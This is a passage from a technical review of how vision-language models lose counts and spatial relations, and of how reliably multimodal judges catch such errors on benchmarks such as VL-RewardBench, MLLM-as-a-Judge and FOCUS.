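Readouts can show where a model loses the count. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear readouts on the outputs of the vision encoder and the connector, and compared their accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The images contained one to four objects, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, the readout was right on 93.1% of images after the encoder and 94.0% after the connector, but the model's answers were right on only 73.8%. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 96.6%, 95.6% and 82.0%. BLIP-2, which was not trained to follow instructions, fell from 95.3% after the connector to 25.0% in its answers.

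As a control, Chandhok and colleagues repeated the training with randomly shuffled labels to check whether the readout was memorising examples. As in *ResVision*, the comparison is still uneven, because the researchers trained the readout for this test but not the models. The comparison shows that the connector passes on a usable difference between three objects and four, but not that the language model could easily have learned to use it.

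Alghisi and colleagues then traced the count through the layers of the language model. After the last of these layers, an output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses its next word from those scores. The researchers recorded the vectors at each stage for their images of one to nine shapes. They trained a linear readout for each stage to identify the number of shapes, using two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing, and rotating the thirds. The encoder's output already contained enough information to identify the number. At the final token of the last layer, the readout was almost perfect, about 30 points more accurate than LLaVA-OneVision's own answers. All five models with a language model showed the same pattern, and the researchers concluded that the output layer caused most of the errors.

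They then retrained only that layer and left the rest of each model unchanged. For the synthetic test, the training images showed other shapes and colours in other positions. For the test on photographs, the researchers trained the layer on 3,000 photographs with up to nine target objects each. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
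|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

The gain on shapes averaged 17 points and reached 21, which is impressive for a change to one layer. But the output layer is itself a linear formula applied to the final vector. If that vector held a clean, general code for number, retraining should have brought the models close to the readout's near-perfect score, yet they averaged 78%. One likely reason is that the readout had an easier test, because it trained on the same kinds of shapes that it later classified. Each layout also appeared in 24 versions with the shapes in the same places, so the readout may have learned to recognise layouts. On photographs, the average gain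 was only 4.5 points, and the models still miscounted in almost four images out of ten. Most errors on photographs must therefore have another cause, such as hidden objects or mistakes about which objects to count.

A harder test, from October 2026, used three-dimensional objects made of 10 to 15 cubes in up to 12 colours, rendered from two opposite sides. An answer was correct only if it gave the right number of cubes for every colour. People answered correctly for 93.3% of the objects. The best of 16 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 7.2%. Asking about one colour at a time barely helped the 12 open models, which counted 33.2% of the colours correctly that way and 32.5% when asked for all the colours at once.

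Depth was part of the difficulty. When the researchers laid out the same cubes as flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and to 89.8% if gold and yellow, which the model often confused, counted as one colour. Still, much of the information needed to count the colours reached the language model from the three-dimensional views. A readout trained on the visual tokens of 800 other objects got every colour count right for 65.0% of the test objects, and its accuracy was still rising with more training examples.

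The researchers then trained the language model on 800 examples without changing the encoder or the connector, and its score on the original views rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. This is stronger evidence than a readout. The same encoder and connector supplied the visual tokens before and after training, so missing detail cannot have been the main cause of the low initial score.

The trained model still did not use its counts consistently. When asked which colours were most common, it was right for 35.0% of the objects when it worked from the images and 74.2% when it received its own earlier counts as text. On objects it had counted perfectly, the two figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. A judge could likewise give the correct number of boats when asked but not use it when grading a description. Park and colleagues would record this as response anchoring, but the cube experiment had no misleading description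 for the model to defer to. Some response anchoring may therefore come from a failure to retrieve what the image shows, rather than from special trust in the text.

For large and clear objects, these results favour the explanation that the language model leaves visual detail unused. *ResVision* similarly found that a readout could count densely packed objects when the model could not. These results do not apply to a buoy that covers a small fraction of a token, which the language model may be unable to recover however it is trained. Even with the cubes, the readout failed on 35.0% of the objects and the trained model on 31.4%. It is unclear how many of these failures come from lost detail and how many more training would fix.

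### Left, right, above and below

Chandhok and colleagues ran the same comparison for spatial relations. Each synthetic image showed one object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another, so chance was again 25%. The results reversed the pattern for counting in some models:

| Model | Readout after encoder | Readout after connector | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
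| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5% | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 50.4% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

Chandhok and colleagues infer from the low scores in the first two columns that the encoder loses the spatial information. That is hard to reconcile with the results of LLaVA-1.5 13B, which answered 74.0% of the questions correctly even though its language model receives the image only through the connector. Vicuna, a language model working without images, got 25.6% right. The visual tokens must therefore contain more spatial information than the readout recovered.

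The gap probably arises because the readout used the average of all the vectors from an image. Averaging mixes the left side with the right, so it can preserve a count much better than a position. The readout's 50% is therefore a minimum for the spatial information the encoder retains. LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP did worse than their own readouts, so they left some of that information unused, as the models in the counting tests did.

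Chandhok and colleagues also suggest that training data explains why models are poor at these questions. Only 0.2% of the examples in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images used to train encoders, describe spatial relations, compared with about 35% of the data that taught LLaVA-1.5 to follow instructions and about 26% for LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-1.5 was also more accurate, at 63.0% against 37.6% for LLaVA-NeXT, but this is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways. The difference between 35% and 26% is also modest for explaining such a large gap in accuracy.

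A more direct test is to train a model on spatial examples and see whether the errors go away. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 560 spatial questions about real scenes. On other questions about relative position, its accuracy rose only from 26.2% to 27.8% with multiple choice and fell from 51.2% to 50.4% when it wrote its own answers. Multiple-choice accuracy improved much more on questions about size and orientation. This is some evidence against the idea that a few more examples would fix left-right errors, though 560 is very few compared with the billions of captions used to train an encoder. The starting scores are also puzzling, because the main results for the same model are 40.1% with multiple choice and 10.9% when it wrote its own answers.

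Another explanation is that the language model attends to the wrong visual tokens. Alghisi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that attention to an object's tokens is crucial for spatial reasoning, and a finding that masking such tokens could reduce accuracy by up to 70%. A model therefore needs the tokens of the buoy and the pier to compare them, but these results don't show that misplaced attention causes most of its ordinary errors.

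To show that attention causes these errors, researchers would have to redirect it and see whether the answers improve. Sengupta and colleagues did this for counting. In one version, they doubled the attention to tokens that overlapped with objects, halved it for the background, and then rescaled the total. Changes like this brought modest gains. If redirecting attention also brought modest gains on spatial relations, attention would be one of several causes of spatial errors.

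Position encoding, the numbers that mark each token's position for the language model, is a third possible cause. In the token-deletion experiment in *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, a shift in those numbers destroyed a model's ability to locate objects but not its ability to answer general questions, so correct numbers are necessary for locating objects. But the experiment disturbed the numbers on purpose, and a model that confuses left and right in an unaltered image may be receiving the correct numbers and using them badly.

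### Spatial relations in real scenes

Synthetic images lack the clutter that judges face. Wasi and colleagues collected 1,400 questions about real scenes, with an average of 21 objects per image, 12 of them partly hidden. On 212 questions about relative position, people chose the right option 91.5% of the time. The best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 66.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Relative position was the model's best category, ahead of depth, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional geometry.

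Scores were lower when models and people had to write their own answers. GPT-5-mini scored highest among the models on relative position, at 49.5%, compared with 69.8% for people. On questions about direction, the type closest to left-right judgments, it scored 58.1%. The drop in the human score suggests that some questions had several defensible answers or that the grading was strict, so the 20-point gap between people and the model is more informative than either score. The grader was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of the answers.

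A multiple-choice question lists the candidate positions, much as a pairwise comparison does, but a judge grading a single description has to work out the alternative itself. The multiple-choice results may therefore overstate how well a judge would check a single description. Neither of the two formats reproduces judging exactly, because both tell the model which objects to compare.

Extended reasoning had uneven effects. Wasi and colleagues report that models with built-in reasoning consistently did better than their counterparts without it, with a gain of 13.1% on multiple-choice questions about relative position. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, hardly benefited on those questions, scoring 56.1% without extended reasoning and 56.6% with it. On written answers, its score fell from 38.7% to 37.1%. Prompts that asked models to reason step by step often reduced accuracy. The researchers also found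 that in crowded scenes, models often confused one object with another or relied on an object's usual size instead of the visual cues. If a judge mistakes a mooring post for the buoy, careful reasoning about its position will still produce a wrong answer.

### Older failures and newer models

Many of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models no longer show some of the failures. The clearest example is counting up to 20 plain shapes. GPT-4o struggled with a dozen triangles, but GPT-6.1 probably would not, since it located hundreds of clear objects at once in the tests by Shi and colleagues. BLIP-2's chance-level answers about one to four objects are also a poor guide to how any current judge would perform.

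Errors from memorized counts have persisted longer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, GPT-5 and Grok-4 showed the same weakness as the five models in the main test. Within the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families, larger versions tended to do worse than smaller ones and gave the memorized answer about 1.26 times as often, possibly because larger models memorize more. Models released in 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.20, failed the test with coloured cubes.

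*Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes a similar split across counting research. Progress on a widely used benchmark has nearly stopped, while newer diagnostic tests still expose errors caused by distractors, hidden objects and ambiguous questions. The paper also warns that a model can write the correct number without finding the objects. A single scene can have several correct counts, since "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars" call for different totals. A judge that counts six boats where a description mentions seven may have missed one, or may not have counted a dinghy as a boat.

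The evidence on left and right comes from older models. The leading models in the test by Wasi and colleagues were InternVL3.5-72B and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, and those in the comparison by Chandhok and colleagues were older still. Newer models may well have narrowed the 25-point gap with people on multiple-choice questions. Counting scores are a poor substitute for spatial tests, because LLaVA-NeXT got the number of objects right 81.2% of the time but their arrangement only 37.6%.

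## Judges compared with human preferences

In the experiments so far, models answered direct questions about images. To measure how well a model judges, researchers show it two answers that people have already compared and check whether it picks the one people preferred. Its accuracy is the share of pairs where it does, and random guessing would give 50%. A wrong verdict can come from a perception failure or from response anchoring, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

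### How VL-RewardBench selected its pairs

VL-RewardBench (Li et al., 2024) is unusual in having a separate error rate for counting. Of its 1,250 pairs, 749 test for hallucination, 318 test reasoning and 183 are general requests.

The hallucination and general pairs come from five existing collections, and people checked the labels. Some of the wrong answers are a model's own mistakes, while others contain errors that someone inserted. The paper's example of a counting error is a question about how many cows are eating. The two answers differ only in the number, five or six, and the source of the answer with six is listed as "injected-noise".

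To make the benchmark hard, Li and colleagues had four small models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judge every pair from these collections. Each model judged each pair three times with the answers in random order, and the majority counted as its verdict. Human annotators then checked only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. They removed pairs with wrong labels, two incorrect answers or answers that differed only in style, along with images with poor quality or resolution problems, which left 932 pairs.

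The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered exam and mathematics questions, GPT-4o drafted a label for each pair of answers, and people checked the labels.

### What the counting figures mean

On the 60 counting pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B picked the wrong answer 74.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL-72B 55.9%. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that basic perception limits judges more than reasoning does.

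The selection of pairs undermines that comparison. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filter models, so it had already misjudged every counting pair. When it judged them again, by a majority of five votes, it got about a quarter right. Its 74.1% error rate therefore shows how consistently it repeats its mistakes, not how often it makes them. Reasoning pairs were not required to have been misjudged by four models, so one would expect a lower error rate on them even if judges were equally good at both tasks.

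The 72B model's error rate is more useful because that model was not used to filter the pairs. At 55.9%, the rate is slightly worse than guessing, but with 60 pairs the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The result is consistent with a judge that cannot tell which count is right, at least on pairs that smaller models get wrong.

On ordinary pairs, judges do much better. Li and colleagues drew random pairs from the same five collections and compared the results with those on their filtered general and hallucination pairs:

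| Judge | Random pairs | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.6% | 25.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.1% | 26.2% |

A developer who labels an unfiltered collection should expect results closer to those in the first column. But even with an overall error rate of 5%, the rate for miscounts could be much higher, because two random answers often differ in many ways and a judge can pick the better one without counting anything.

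The benchmark is less informative about the other kinds of error. Position errors are part of "recognition", a class of 184 pairs on which Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong 80.9% of the time. The largest class, existence errors, has 531 pairs, but the annotators' guidelines define these as asserting something that isn't in the image. Answers that leave out an object, such as the buoy, have no category of their own. The benchmark also doesn't record object size, and removing images with resolution problems probably excluded some of the hardest cases with small objects.

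In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), Zou and colleagues checked the data by hand and found many labelling mistakes. All four examples they print from VL-RewardBench involve a count or a position. In one, the annotators preferred an answer that mentions a single track in the snow, although the photograph shows several. In another, they preferred "27 flags" to "too many to count" when there were far more than 27.

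In a third example, the question is which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers say left, but the longer one places the flag to the right of the car, which contradicts its own advice. Li and colleagues print this pair as their example of a position error, with the short answer preferred, while Zou and colleagues print it as a labelling mistake, with the long answer preferred. One of the papers must have the label reversed. In a class of 60 counting pairs, each wrong label shifts the error rate by 1.7 points, so a handful would change the rate noticeably.

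### Repeated votes and critic training

Li and colleagues tested whether several votes per pair are better than one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. But going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Majority voting lowers the accuracy of any judge that is usually wrong. If each vote were independent and had a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right only 32% of the time. The actual losses were smaller, presumably because a judge tends to give the same verdict each time.

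Another test used critic training, in which a model learns from examples of how to judge answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B reached 52.9% after training on single-answer scoring, a gain of 14.7 points, and 47.4% after training on pairwise comparison. These gains are less impressive than they look because the untrained model started at 38.2%, almost 12 points below the score expected from random guessing. A close relative of this model was among the four filters, and almost any training that changed how it judged answers would probably have moved its score towards 50%.

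Single-answer scoring beat pairwise comparison by 9.1 points on the hallucination pairs. A second answer gives the judge a cue about what to check, but it also lets the judge compare style and detail, which may have mattered more here. The pairwise critic did better on reasoning pairs, at 60.0%.

### Scores from newer judges

Since 2024, developers have trained judges specifically for this kind of task, and these score higher on VL-RewardBench. The figures below for Skywork-VL-Reward come from *Learning What Matters* (2026), and those for R1-Reward come from *MSRL* (2026). Both judges have 7 billion parameters.

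| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| R1-Reward | 63.8% | 85.7% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| Linear head on Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 64.9% |

Another trained judge, described in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), averaged 70.0%. Training does not guarantee a good score, since MM-RLHF-Reward, which also has 7 billion parameters, got only 50.2% of all pairs right.

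The biggest improvement is on hallucination, but it is unclear how much of it would carry over to new images. The benchmark took its hallucination pairs from public collections that developers also use as training data, so a trained judge may have seen some of them. The scores also don't show whether the judges got better at counting. None of the judges in the table is among the leading general models of late 2026, and even a paper from October 2026 used GPT-4o as its reference point.

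The table's last row comes from that paper, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers left Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a linear head on one of its intermediate layers. Like the readouts for counting, the head computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, and this sum is the answer's score. For training, the researchers took captions from the web and made worse versions, for example by changing a single word that gave a colour, number, size or position. The head learned to score the original caption above the altered one. None of the training prompts appeared in the benchmarks.

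With the 8B model, this head got 76.5% of the hallucination pairs right, compared with 55.4% when the researchers chose the answer to which the same model assigned a higher probability. Here too, the model contained information that its ordinary output used poorly. However, the head had an advantage because some wrong answers in VL-RewardBench are altered versions of correct descriptions, like those in its training data.

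Judges with similar overall scores can have different abilities. In another experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues trained two heads on different quarters of the altered captions. The heads effectively tied on a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, with scores of 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on hallucination pairs, 78.4% to 72.0%, but the first did better on reasoning. A developer could not have told from the Multimodal RewardBench scores alone which head was better at noticing false details.

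### Choosing the best of several answers

Li and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test whether a judge's score on VL-RewardBench predicts how well it selects answers. Two 7B models each generated eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions with images, and each of six judges chose among them. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores generally brought larger gains, with a correlation of 0.91 for one model and 0.95 for the other.

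These correlations are strong, but six judges is a small sample, and some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, so a judge that can solve exam questions will do well on both. The experiment also doesn't test whether judges with high scores choose well between descriptions that differ in a count or a position.

Li, Fan and colleagues had less success with their linear heads. On hard questions about photographs, where a model's most common answer was often wrong, the 2B head outperformed the 8B head by 3.6 points at choosing answers, although the 8B head scored higher on VL-RewardBench. For captions, none of the heads trained on altered text reduced hallucination compared with the model's default output.

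The researchers trained another head on the captioning model's own answers, which a simple program had marked as correct or wrong. When this head chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than in the default output. Yet it scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while the two heads it outperformed at choosing captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. A developer who picked a judge by its benchmark score would therefore have passed over the head that best avoided absent objects. The program that marked the answers also measured this result, and it checked only for objects, so the gain may not extend to counts or positions.

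### Do other benchmarks separate these errors?

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, collected 5,211 pairs in six areas. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, both with 72.0% overall, closely followed by GPT-4o. The results vary widely with the type of answer:

| Judge | Short answers to visual questions | Long answers, one correct and one incorrect |
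|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 77.1% | 60.0% |

The short answers are multiple-choice options or whole numbers, including counts of objects. The right and wrong answers differ only in the option or number given, so it is clear what the judge has to check. In the second column, the judge has to find the error in a long caption or a reply to an instruction. The columns also use different questions and images, so length is not the only difference between them. Still, a judge that can choose correctly between "7" and "8" may well miss the same error in a paragraph.

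The labels for long answers may overlook small errors. Annotators disagreed too often at first, so Yasunaga and colleagues told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions. This raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%. An annotator who followed the instruction could reasonably have accepted an answer that counted eight boats instead of seven, and a judge that penalised the miscount would then have been marked wrong. The benchmark covers counting and spatial questions but has no separate scores for them.

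Its successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, has different tasks, including judging images that models have generated or edited, as well as reasoning. Li, Fan and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 64.6% across the four tasks as an ordinary judge, compared with 59.9% for their linear head on the same model.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces MR²Bench-Image, for which people ranked eight answers to each of 240 prompts. The answers came from models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their mistakes should be more realistic than those in older collections. Here too, the categories are visual questions, safety and reasoning rather than types of error.

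Benchmarks with planted errors come closer to measuring each type of error separately. *VIABLE* (2026) separates spatial errors from missed details but groups wrong quantities with wrong objects. *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has a separate test for spatial relations, on which GPT-4o scored 48.2 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for errors in general. None of these benchmarks has separate figures for all three of miscounts, missed small objects and reversed spatial relations.

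### Judging without the image

If judges relied on the image to catch errors, they should do much worse without it. Zou and colleagues tested this on VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge, after correcting the labels they considered wrong. The pairwise part of MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs, with images from 14 datasets and answers from six models. Their measure is the accuracy that a judge gains from seeing the image:

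Image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, a gain of 0.99 points, or a net difference of about 77 pairs. The largest gain among six judges was 2.89 points, and two of the LLaVA models did slightly better without the image. On VL-RewardBench, the gains ranged from 1.88 to 4.02 points.

To find out what the judges relied on instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. GPT-4o saw only the text, and its choices matched those of human annotators on 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% from the other. The researchers then split the pairs into those where people had preferred the more informative answer and those where they had rejected it. A judge's informativeness bias is the difference in its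 accuracy between the two groups:

Informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they rejected it

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the results were:

| Judge | More informative answer preferred | More informative answer rejected | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 points |
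| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 points |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 points |

When the more informative answer was the wrong choice, GPT-4o picked it almost three times out of four. Its overall accuracy was still 66.45%, but only because such pairs make up just 32% of the benchmark. When Zou and colleagues removed other pairs until these made up half, accuracy fell to around 55%. Averaging the first two columns, which weights both kinds of pair equally, gives a similar 55.8% for GPT-4o and a somewhat better 59.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

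The formula treats the human labels as perfect, so a person would have a bias of zero by definition. Two people who label the same pairs don't always agree, and a second annotator might also show some preference for detail. Without a second annotator's labels for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 59 points is peculiar to machines. GPT-4o also classified which answers were informative, which could exaggerate its measured bias, but LLaVA-1.6-34B had a slightly higher bias, at 60.2 points.

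### Why the image adds so little

A judge may use the image and still gain little accuracy from it. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, always choosing the more informative answer would be right about 68% of the time, as often as the best of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested. When a benchmark rewards this rule, the image has less room to improve a judge's accuracy.

For many pairs, a judge hardly needs the image. One question in the benchmark asks what some red street signs mean. Both answers correctly say that vehicles may not enter, and people preferred the one with more explanation. A judge can reach the same verdict from the text, regardless of how well it interprets images.

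The overall gain can also mask larger effects that cancel out. Without the image, every judge's informativeness bias grew, in one case by 18.6 points, so the image must have been changing verdicts. Suppose the image raises accuracy by 14 points on the 32% of pairs where the more informative answer is wrong, because the judge spots some errors. Suppose it also lowers accuracy by 5 points on the rest, perhaps because the judge misreads the image and rejects good answers. The net gain would be about 1 point, the same as GPT-4o's.

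But the benchmark only partly explains the result. Even with the image, GPT-4o got only 26.3% of the pairs right when the more informative answer was wrong. Checking the image should help most on these pairs, and there are enough of them for a good judge to gain far more than 1 point.

### Controlling for length

More informative answers are usually longer, and language models that judge text are known to favour longer answers. Zou and colleagues measured this length bias separately, as the difference in accuracy between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The difference was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well below their informativeness biases of 59.0 and 40.6.

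They then made the answers in each pair almost equally long. GPT-4o padded the shorter one with repetition and wordier phrasing, under instructions to add no new information, and the researchers kept the pairs that ended up within five words of each other. Informativeness bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge changed as follows:

| Judge | Original answers | Equal length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 points | 44.6 points |
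| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 points | 40.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 points | 33.7 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 points | 36.7 points |

Length explains part of the bias, but most of it remains. Padding is an imperfect control because it makes an answer repetitive. When the shorter answer was correct, a judge may have marked it down for the repetition, which would make the remaining bias look larger than it is. In the harbour example, cutting the "soft morning light" from the wrong description would be a cleaner test than padding the correct one.

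### Judges that contradict their own answers

Zou and colleagues argue that the judge can often see the error in the detailed answer it favours. When they asked it the original question directly, without the two candidate answers, its reply in some cases agreed with the answer it had rejected.

In one case, the image shows an open book, and the question is what text appears at the top of the left page. One answer correctly gives the title, "Traditions and Foods of the Orthodox Catholic Church". The other describes both pages at length, places this title on the right page and gives a photo caption as the text on the left. GPT-4o preferred the long answer and wrongly placed the title on the right page in its explanation. When asked the question directly, it read the title correctly from the left page.

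This is response anchoring by Park and colleagues' test. GPT-4o's explanation described the image wrongly, in agreement with the answer it was judging, so it didn't detect the mistake and then excuse it because of the extra detail. Other cases look similar. Llama-3.2-90B accepted that a motorcyclist's cigarette was in his hand, though on its own it had placed the cigarette in his mouth. Phi-4-multimodal accepted that a laptop was silver, though it had itself described the laptop as black.

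These examples show that response anchoring happens, but not how common it is. Another of the paper's experiments gives a rough idea. Before testing their own remedy, BIRCH, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question and then judge the pair with its answer as a reference. On pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, accuracy rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. If GPT-4o had usually known the right answer but failed to use it when judging, the reference should have helped more. Either it misread many of these images, or it continued to favour the more detailed answer even when its own reference answer was correct.

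## Judges tested with planted errors

Pairs of descriptions that people have compared rarely differ by only one mistake, so researchers also make pairs by planting an error in a correct description. For example, they change "seven boats" to "eight boats" in a description of a harbour and nothing else. Both versions then have the same style and level of detail, so a judge that scores them equally has either missed the error or failed to penalise it.

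### How FOCUS plants its errors

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, FOCUS, for *Seeing Isn't Believing*. Of its 4,089 altered outputs, 3,097 contain real errors and 992 contain only harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that a judge should not penalise. More than half of the outputs concern images generated by models. The rest are written answers about images, of which 1,253 contain real errors and 473 contain only harmless edits.

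The researchers chose 600 questions with images from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them, and people reviewed the answers. The same model then wrote altered versions, each with one of 18 kinds of error. Reviewers compared every altered answer with the original and kept it as a real error only if the mistake was subtle but deserved a lower score. The set includes 90 spatial swaps, 86 numerical errors, 83 invented details and 64 omissions.

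One planted spatial error reverses the depth order of a cardboard tiger and some cereal boxes in a supermarket. In the original answer, the tiger sticks out into the aisle and hides the boxes behind it. In the altered answer, it stands further back and the boxes partly hide it. Both arrangements are plausible, and telling left from right would not help a judge detect the error.

In the numerical example, Gemini changed the billboard percentage from 25 to 20 and redid the rest of the calculation to match, so the final number of commuters rose from 75,000 to 76,000. The arithmetic is correct, so a judge can catch the mistake only by checking the billboard. The numerical class also covers counts, such as "3 dogs" changed to "5 dogs".

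In one example of an omission, the original answer mentions 12 sheep and 3 alpacas in a pasture, and the altered answer leaves out both numbers. Everything left is true, so to mark it down, a judge has to check it against the question, which asked for a count.

### How often judges missed the errors

Four judges graded the answers, all at their highest reasoning setting. In single-answer scoring, a miss means that the altered answer got the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, it means that the judge did anything other than choose the original, so a tie or a verdict of "both unacceptable" also counts. With the basic prompts, the judges missed these shares of the real errors:

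| Judge | Single-answer scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 14.3% |

Every judge did better on FOCUS with pairwise comparison than with single-answer scoring. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, however, a critic trained on single-answer scoring beat one trained on pairwise comparison. The answers in FOCUS are nearly identical apart from the error, so a judge that sees both can find it easily. Different models' answers about the same image would share far less wording, so the advantage of pairwise comparison may be smaller in practice.

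The rating scale also favours pairwise comparison, because a judge that notices a small mistake may still give both answers a 4 out of 5, but can use that mistake to choose between them when asked which is better.

Gemini's lead may be inflated because Gemini wrote the original answers. If reviewers left a doubtful detail in an answer, the "correct" answer matches Gemini's reading of the image, and another judge could lose marks for reasonably disagreeing. In pairwise comparison, Gemini beat Qwen by only 1.2 points, and such cases could easily account for a gap that small.

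### What a changed score proves

A changed score is weak evidence that a judge caught an error, because scores also change when nothing is wrong. The harmless edits show how often this happens. With the basic single-answer prompt, scores changed as follows:

| Judge | Changed after a real error | Changed after a harmless edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 11.1 points |
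| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4% | 50.0% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 3.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 1.5 points |

With samples of this size, differences below about 5 points could be due to chance. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the figures therefore don't clearly show that a real error affected the score more often than a paraphrase did.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose a judge detects a share d of the real errors and always changes its score when it does. Suppose also that its other scores change as often as they do for harmless edits. Then:

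Real errors with an unchanged score = (1 − d) × harmless edits with an unchanged score

For Gemini, 32.3% = (1 − d) × 43.4%, so d is about 26%. The same calculation gives 19% for Qwen, 8% for GPT-5.4 and 3% for Claude. These estimates are too low if the harmless edits changed more words than the real errors did, because a longer rewrite is more likely to change a judge's score. Having each judge grade the same answer twice would measure the background rate more directly.

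The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a judge that raised its score for the eight-boat description would count as having caught the error under Khan and colleagues' definition.

Pairwise comparison has a similar problem. The right verdict on a harmless edit is a tie, but the judges called a tie for only 13% to 18% of these edits. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two answers tends to prefer one even when they are equally good. Their figures do not show which answer the judges preferred. If it was usually the original, some of the judges' success on real errors could come from a preference for the original wording, and the miss rates of 13% to 23% would be too low.

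### Named criteria and longer reasoning

Khan and colleagues tried prompting judges to score several criteria separately, such as relevance, trustworthiness, visual grounding and completeness. In single-answer scoring, this reduced Claude's miss rate from 41.6% to 24.6% and GPT-5.4's from 44.1% to 28.2%, and the other two judges also improved. Based on such results, they recommend named criteria, though mainly for pairwise comparison.

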